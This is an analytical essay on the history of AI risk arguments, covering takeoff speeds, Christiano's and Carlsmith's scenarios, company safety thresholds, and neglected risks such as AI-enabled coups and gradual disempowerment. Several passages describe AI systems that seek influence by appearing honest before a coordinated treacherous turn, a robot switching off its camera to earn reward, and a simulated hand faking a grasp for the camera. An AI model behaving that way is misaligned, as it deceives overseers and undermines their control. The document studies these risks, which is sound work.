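By the end of the 2010s, many safety researchers found a gradual takeoff more plausible. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) found that three parts of Bostrom's case depended on a sudden jump.

| Part of the case | If ability jumps | If ability rises gradually |
|---|---|---|
| One system gains a decisive strategic advantage | Nothing else is close to it | Rivals are nearly as capable |
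| People cannot learn by trial and error | The first serious mistake is the last | Weaker systems make similar mistakes earlier |
| A treacherous turn takes people by surprise | The first AI that tries to deceive people is already good at it | Weaker AIs try, and people catch them |

The last column is too optimistic, because people may notice a fault and still be unable to fix it. One reader of Adamczewski's summary imagined decades of worsening accidents in which nobody could solve the problem, some countries banned the research and others accelerated it. This reader was confident only that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough. Another reader pointed out that people might keep using a slightly misaligned system because it was still useful.

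Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, had argued that one faction could also get far enough ahead of its rivals to gain the power to take over the world in a gradual takeoff, even if AI's effects resembled a much faster Industrial Revolution. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and recommended against including the original post in LessWrong's review of the year. It therefore remained unsettled whether a fast takeoff would let one group dominate and whether a gradual one would prevent it.

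*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described how people could lose control without any machine suddenly seizing it. The first of its two parts is about goals that are easy to measure. People can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not whether electing that candidate would help to create the society the voter wants. Machine learning helps much more with the first kind of task than with the second. Police forces might reduce reported crime by hiding their failures, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while people would notice and choose better measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct. Many would still be getting richer, and there might never be a day when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

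The second part is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep whichever systems score well in training. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because it needs a good score to be used. If people then give more power to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain power. Such systems would behave usefully until society depended on so much automation that it could not recover if many machines failed together. A war or a cyberattack might then start a cascade of failures. Christiano added that if people were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that could serve as a warning.

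In this kind of treacherous turn, many systems change their behaviour at about the same time because their reasons for behaving well have gone. It doesn't depend on one machine or a jump in ability. Gradual progress is therefore less reassuring than Adamczewski's analysis might suggest, as early systems could have good reasons not to try anything that people would catch. Christiano still thought a fast takeoff would be worse, and expected it to cause much the same problems inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

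Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also avoids relying on an intelligence explosion. It begins with AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that makes and carries out plans. Carlsmith then estimated the probability of each step towards catastrophe, given the ones before it:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

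Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" sets out an argument in steps, from people being able to build powerful, agentic AI systems by 2070 to the loss of human power being an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate of the risk to more than 10 percent. A sudden takeoff would make some of the steps more likely, but the argument does not require one.

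Gradual progress strengthens the case for studying existing systems. If each generation of AI develops from the last in fairly small steps, a safety method that works on today's models has a reasonable chance of working on the next ones. Researchers can see where the method begins to fail and repair it. They can also show the failures to governments and companies that would ignore a theoretical argument. But people still cannot rehearse the first situation in which a failure would be permanent, and researchers disagree about how much earlier situations can teach them about it.

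It is less clear how many researchers changed their priorities because they had changed their minds about takeoff. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo wrote that the people at a conference that January had at least six distinct reasons for working on the subject, and that a person could accept any one of them and reject the rest. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and that it was often uncertain which ones motivated people. Some of those who worried most about a sudden jump may have thought it unlikely but serious enough to prepare for.

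### Safety research without a singularity

Some of the researchers who turned to existing systems had never accepted MIRI's strategy. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell arranged a conversation with MIRI, which kept a transcript (MIRI 2013). He said he often discussed MIRI's work with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, and that they would say to one another, "That's a bad strategy." He added that they did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

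In 2016 Amodei and Steinhardt, with Chris Olah, Christiano and two others, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They considered accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Much public discussion of accidents had been about superintelligent machines with the wrong goals, but they thought that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to make progress. Their main example was a cleaning robot, and they used it to illustrate five problems:

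- The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- It earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- It cannot ask a person to check every small decision, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous on a factory floor.

Researchers could study all five problems in *Concrete Problems* with the machine learning of 2016. MIRI was moving in the same direction. Taylor et al. (2016) proposed eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems and noted that many of them already interested the wider field. One of the eight, avoiding large side effects, was also in *Concrete Problems*.

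The following year, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements of which of two short clips was better. Companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots. OpenAI also reported a failure in which a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Through this experiment, the researchers found a small case of what Christiano later feared on the scale of a society.

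The order of events suggests that progress in machine learning changed the research more than the debate about takeoff did. *Concrete Problems* appeared two years before Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds and three years before Adamczewski's account. Neural networks had become good enough that their failures were worth studying, so researchers no longer had to imagine the systems they wanted to make safe. The prospect of a gradual takeoff then gave them another reason to think these failures mattered for the long term. The two lines of research were never completely separate, though. Christiano had been debating Bostrom's book in 2014, and the possibility of superintelligence may have drawn him and others to problems they could justify without it.

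### The explosion as a trigger for safeguards

The intelligence explosion has returned as a threshold in AI companies' safety policies. These policies list abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company must have in place when a model has those abilities.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when it helps each researcher as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. The "Critical" level is recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI defined as fully automated AI research. One sign would be "a superhuman research-scientist agent", and the other would be several months in which AI produced improvements like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024. OpenAI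 committed to halting further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also had two thresholds in its 2025 versions. The lower one was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The higher one was "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", roughly two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Both required stronger protection against model theft. At the lower threshold, Anthropic also had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks from models that pursue misaligned goals. Doubling the pace of progress is still a threshold in the policy, and Anthropic expects that it may reach that threshold soon.

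The companies' policies share Good's worry about an intelligence explosion, but they assume a takeoff gradual enough for people to see it coming and intervene. A threshold is useless if AI passes it before anyone has measured anything. OpenAI's second sign of the "Critical" level illustrates the difficulty of measuring in time. If progress is five times as fast as in 2024 and the company waits four months to be sure, AI will by then have advanced as much as it would have in twenty months at the 2024 rate.

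Anthropic's threshold has a similar problem, even though it is set at a much lower speed. The margin of error in METR's estimate ranges from well below a doubling to well above it, so even outsiders working inside the company could not tell whether the pace had doubled.

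## Which risks were neglected, and was the idea of a singularity to blame?

A company could satisfy every threshold in its safety policy, build a superintelligence that obeys orders perfectly, and then order it to overthrow a government. People had worried for decades that a small group might take power this way, but few studied how it would happen until 2025. The evidence only partly supports blaming the idea of an intelligence explosion for this neglect. People who expected an explosion thought mainly about the machine's goals, which helps explain why some researchers took up misaligned superintelligence so early, but their belief explains less well why the other risks were not studied until later.

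A fairer way to judge whether a risk was neglected is to compare the amount of research on it with how important people in the field considered it. A small amount of research is not enough evidence by itself, because some risks deserve little.

### What researchers feared and what they studied

An online survey from August 2020 allows a rough comparison. It went to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations such as MIRI, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. In one, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, one about goals that are easy to measure and the other about AI systems that seek influence. The last two were deliberate misuse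 of AI and a war that AI had made worse.

The median estimate for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and "other scenarios" got 20 percent. But Bostrom's scenario had received far more scrutiny than the rest. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and most of the "other scenarios" that respondents described had not been written up publicly. So war, misuse and a gradual loss of control were all neglected in 2020, judged by the field's own estimates.

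Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 96 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 percent or less. The median respondent rated their own confidence at two on a scale from zero to six. The survey covered only existential catastrophes, so it can't show how much these researchers cared about discrimination by existing software or the suffering of digital minds. It also didn't list concentration of power as a separate option.

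Since their first year in the field, 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for Bostrom's scenario. Some may still have found a fast takeoff plausible but come to think that something else would go wrong first.

### Five candidates

Three works from 2025 discussed several of the neglected subjects at length. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a paper on AI-enabled coups, which Davidson discussed in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, covered a much wider range of dangers.

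| Risk | Early mention | First sustained research | Meaning of "singularity" that hid it | Meaning that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Vinge's "sinister elite", 1993; Sandberg's dominant group, 1998 | Economists by 2018; Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on coups, 2025 | Intelligence explosion, with one Friendly AI in charge | Growth that keeps speeding up |
| Gradual disempowerment | Drexler's remark about unwanted citizens, which Vinge repeated in 1993 | Christiano, 2019; Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Intelligence explosion, with a sudden loss of control | Institutions that cannot keep up |
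| Misuse and conflict | Von Neumann, 1955 | Work on malicious uses of AI by 2018 | Intelligence explosion, with the machine as the main danger | Institutions that cannot keep up |
| Harms from systems in use | Studies of bias in computer systems, before the mid-2000s | Research on fair machine learning in the 2010s | All of them, since all look ahead | None |
| Welfare of digital minds | Good's question about pain, 1965 | Scattered work by 2024, still thin in 2025 | Unpredictability thesis | Creation of superhuman minds |

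The last two columns are interpretation. No author in this history recorded dropping a risk because of what the word "singularity" meant.

**Concentration of power.** Dictators still need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they fall if too many refuse. Forethought describes how AI could remove this check. If the machines that run an army and a civil service obey one person, that person needs very few supporters. They might be an outsider who breaks into the systems, an insider who has planted hidden instructions, or a leader who already controls them. Such a coup could well come before any takeover by misaligned AI, because machines can seize power more easily when powerful people help them.

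Forethought also gives a toy model of why faster growth could concentrate power. Suppose that two economies follow the same curve and differ only in that one started a step earlier. If both grow exponentially, as e^t, the leader stays about 2.7 times as large as the follower. If they grow as e^(t²), so that the growth rate itself keeps rising, the leader is about 2.7 times as large at t = 0, 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. Davidson worked on takeoff speeds before he studied coups, so thinking about an explosion may have led him to examine this neglected risk.

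**Gradual disempowerment.** Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does all of this work more cheaply, competition pushes companies and states to replace people, and institutions lose the need that kept them responsive.

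States that live on oil revenue give some idea of the result, because they depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, might make this worse. Citizens would then rely on the government for income, while the government would no longer need them. Aligning individual AI systems would not be enough, because every system involved might be doing exactly what its owner asked.

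Some believers in a fast takeoff had seen this possibility. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's warning from 2002 that evolutionary development might erode humanity's potential or even its core values. In *Superintelligence* he imagined a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has vanished from it, a "Disneyland with no children". Bostrom is best known for describing an intelligence explosion, but that idea did not stop him from seeing the slower danger. Even so, the study of that danger didn't become a research programme.

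Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that societies would slide so passively. He objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people who feel their freedom threatened tend to fight back, and China, Europe and the United States are likely to react differently. He also proposes another meaning of the word. A "social singularity" is a break in society that people cause by expecting a technological singularity, and it might prevent the technological one. This meaning returns to human affairs, the subject of Ulam's sentence about von Neumann.

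His objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but people need leverage to resist. Workers can strike because employers need them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. A backlash is therefore much more likely to succeed while people still do most of the work, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see.

**Misuse and conflict.** This subject was neglected in 2020 but is less so now. By January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues counted deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and new biological weapons, as one of the two scenarios that dominated discussion of AI risk. War has had less attention. Forethought imagines the history of the twentieth century at ten times the speed, with the Cuban Missile Crisis over in 31 hours. It also worries that a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent to a rival's missile defences might strike first. Von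 Neumann would have recognised both problems. A newer danger is the armed drone the size of a large beetle. Forethought calculates that one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. (The dimensions it gives for the drone make it nearer one and a quarter hangars.)

**Harms from systems in use.** AI safety researchers did little about biased software, but others did a great deal. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares three research fields by the danger that motivates each: extinction for AI safety, inequity for fair machine learning, and accidents for work on robots and other machines that operate among people. It traces AI safety partly to old worries about a "technological singularity" and partly to the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure. Fair machine learning grew out of research on data mining, and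 journalists spurred it by exposing racial disparities in software that American courts used before trial.

Fair machine learning has had its own conference since 2017, while AI safety still had none in 2021. By that measure, present harms were the better-established subject. Because the two fields were divided, few people studied how one kind of harm might lead to the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) tried to connect them by suggesting ways existing systems could raise the risk from other sources of catastrophe.

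**Welfare of digital minds.** Good asked in 1965 whether his machine could feel pain, and nobody can answer yet because nobody knows what makes any system conscious. Companies may therefore build vast numbers of minds without being able to agree whether they suffer. Forethought finds that almost nobody has tried to work out what legal protection for them would look like. Ordinary rights fit them badly because a program can split into many copies, and somebody can restart it from a saved file after it has asked to stop.

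This risk also overlaps with the others. A digital mind that can own property and make contracts has less reason to seize power by force, but it also has more legitimate power. Whether this risk counts as neglected depends largely on how likely digital minds are to be conscious, which researchers don't agree on.

### If the first superintelligence settles everything

The clearest way for the idea of an explosion to have hidden other risks is a belief that Forethought calls "all or nothing". Many people who expect superintelligence think that the outcome depends on alignment alone. If people fail at it, they lose everything, and if they succeed, the aligned superintelligence solves their other problems. In symbols, with the other dangers written out,

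P(good outcome) = P(AI is aligned) × P(people avoid the other dangers, if AI is aligned)

and a believer in all or nothing sets the second factor to 1. Yudkowsky's formula of 2001 for humanity's chance of survival had no such factor at all.

To use invented numbers, if the two factors are 50 and 60 percent, the chance of a good outcome is their product, 30 percent. Raising the first factor to 55 percent or the second to 66 percent would increase that chance to 33 percent. If thousands of people have worked on the first factor and hardly anyone on the second, improving the second may well be easier.

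Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that the second factor is 1. A coup might happen before any aligned superintelligence exists to prevent it, and the plotters would then control the superintelligence. Treaties take years to negotiate. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to agree to them. For example, two countries could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will leave the other a share. If a country's benefit grows with the square root of its resources, and having all the world's resources is worth 1, then a guaranteed fifth of them is worth 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of having them all is worth only 0.2.

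Forethought accepts that some problems can wait. Nanotechnology, for example, will probably arrive late enough for AI to do most of the preparation. Forethought also considers an intelligence explosion more likely than not this century, so expecting one need not by itself lead people to overlook coups or digital minds. The neglect came from an optimistic assumption about what follows success, which a strict believer in Vinge's unpredictability thesis could not have made.

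### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics complain more broadly that imagined catastrophes distract people from real ones. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the view that worries about extinction draw research and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that none of the developments Good's argument needs had happened in sixty years, while lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power were already evident. The first claim has dated quickly, since METR now attributes much of Anthropic's faster progress to AI, but the second doesn't depend on it.

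Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws the public's attention away from immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants remained more convinced that AI could and would cause immediate harms than that it could cause such a catastrophe.

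One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. There is therefore fairly good evidence that reading a few headlines about existential risk once does not distract people from immediate harms.

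It is much weaker evidence about research, because a foundation cannot spend the same money on two risks, even though a person can worry about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments did not test funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed research on AI safety in *AI Safety for Everyone*. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. This gave 2,783 candidates. They kept 383, excluding papers that were too narrow or not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI. The largest of their eight categories was noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which includes papers on machines that resist correction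 and the few papers directly about existential risk.

The review concludes that AI safety is far broader than its reputation. That is convincing for the peer-reviewed literature, but the review left out the online forums and most of the preprints where people who worry about superintelligence publish. Its search terms also did not include "fair" or "bias", so a paper on discrimination would appear only if it used one of the other terms. The review shows that many researchers work on the reliability of existing systems, but not whether the community that grew up around the singularity, or anyone else, neglected social harms.

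### The TESCREAL critique

In a 2024 paper, Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres, a philosopher, blamed the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) on seven connected ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The initials spell TESCREAL. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space, effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

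In the paper's abstract, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain common in the movement, that its systems hurt marginalised groups and centralise power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders escape accountability. They also argue, on engineering grounds, that people can write safety procedures only for a system with a defined task. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the paper, stresses that the builders of AGI cannot agree on what it is.

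This critique is strongest as an explanation of why concentration of power was neglected. If the people who define AI risk share money, friends and a vision of the future with the people who build AI, they will tend to worry more about the machine than about its owners. The history of the singularity offers some support for this. For example, DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit.

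In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan doubts that the label explains anything and calls the beliefs only loosely connected. The disagreements between Kurzweil and Yudkowsky over risk, and between More and Bostrom over government, support this. It is also hard to explain the race to build AGI by these ideologies if some of them produced the loudest warnings against building it. Globaia notes that the TESCREAL paper's claim concerns the ideologies behind the race, so individuals need not hold all the views. That makes the claim more plausible but harder to test on any particular researcher's choices.

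A further difficulty for the critique is that the movement that supposedly hid this risk also studied it. MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism and is a leading longtermist, put human takeover near the top of the list he and Moorhouse published in 2025. A defender of the critique could fairly answer that the movement took a long time to study it. An idea's roots in eugenics can suggest where to look for bias, but showing that bias changed research priorities requires evidence about those priorities.

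The engineering argument does not depend on this history and is the hardest part to dismiss. Companies test general systems for particular dangerous abilities, but only those somebody has thought of. Building systems for defined tasks would not remove every neglected risk, though. A thousand specialised systems that each replaced one occupation could disempower people about as thoroughly as a single general one.

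### Other explanations

Researchers could have neglected these risks for more ordinary reasons, such as funding. The donors who kept MIRI running already cared about superintelligence, and Andrus and colleagues note that charities devoted to long-term existential risk took an interest in AI safety. Donors who want to prevent extinction will naturally pay for work on it, but they choose that cause because of what they believe, so the idea of an intelligence explosion had its effect partly through their money.

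**Tractability** is another explanation. A single machine with a single goal is easier to describe mathematically than a society that slowly loses its influence. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues argue in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) that each field comes to prefer certain simplifications. AI safety researchers like to treat human values as unknown quantities that a machine can learn from behaviour, which lets them avoid deciding which values are at stake. Tractability explains the neglect of gradual disempowerment quite well, since Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it. It explains the neglect of coups less well, because scholars have long studied how rulers keep and lose power, and AI researchers could have asked them.

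**The founders' interests** also mattered. Yudkowsky was a programmer and Bostrom a philosopher, and people tend to recruit others who like the same problems. Ahmed and colleagues, whom Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite on the narrowing of the debate, treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", and such a community can overlook a subject without anyone deciding to. Superintelligence probably also drew attention because it makes a good story. An expert in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* called it "a very easy thing to talk about", which does not necessarily make it the greatest risk. Financial interests may have mattered too. AI companies employ many safety researchers, and a company's leaders are among the people who could misuse its most powerful models. It is awkward for an employee to study that possibility, though none of these works shows that anyone avoided it for this reason.

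**The lack of capable systems** explains the timing best. Nobody could measure how AI changes a civil service before civil servants used it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers had multiplied since 2016, and they assume the spread of deep learning was part of the reason. The study of unfair software likewise grew once institutions began using such software to make decisions about people.

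Around 2000, almost nobody did sustained work on any danger from advanced AI, so the neglect of coups and digital minds needs no special explanation. The exception was misaligned superintelligence, which a few people did study. The idea of an intelligence explosion explains this well, because Good's argument gave people a reason to start before the machines existed. By the late 2010s the field had money, staff and working systems, so the lack of these was no longer a good excuse for neglecting other risks. By 2020 its own members thought war and misuse about as likely to cause a catastrophe as Bostrom's scenario. From then on, the all-or-nothing view deserves more of the blame, together with habit and the preferences of funders.

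How much more is unknown, because the candidate causes usually occurred together. Each would leave somewhat different traces.

| If the main cause was | Researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Belief in an explosion | People who expected a slow takeoff worked on coups and disempowerment earlier than colleagues with the same funders |
| Funding | Donors turned down proposals on these subjects, and work began when new donors arrived |
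| Tractability | People called the subjects important but gave them up for want of a method |
| Founders' or employers' interests | Political scientists and researchers outside the companies took up concentration of power first |
| Lack of capable systems | Work on all the neglected risks grew soon after AI improved, whatever people believed about takeoff |

The few known cases give mixed evidence. Christiano expected a slow takeoff and in 2019 described a gradual loss of control, which fits the first row. Davidson thought a fast takeoff quite possible but still turned to the risk of coups, which does not fit that row. The cluster of major works in 2025 fits the last row, but a change in fashion or funding could also explain it.

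It should be possible to get better evidence. The forums that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out contain many years of dated posts in which researchers stated both their beliefs about takeoff and their plans. Funders could publish the proposals they rejected. Anyone who repeats the 2020 survey could ask respondents both which catastrophe they expect and how they divide their working hours, then compare each person's two answers.
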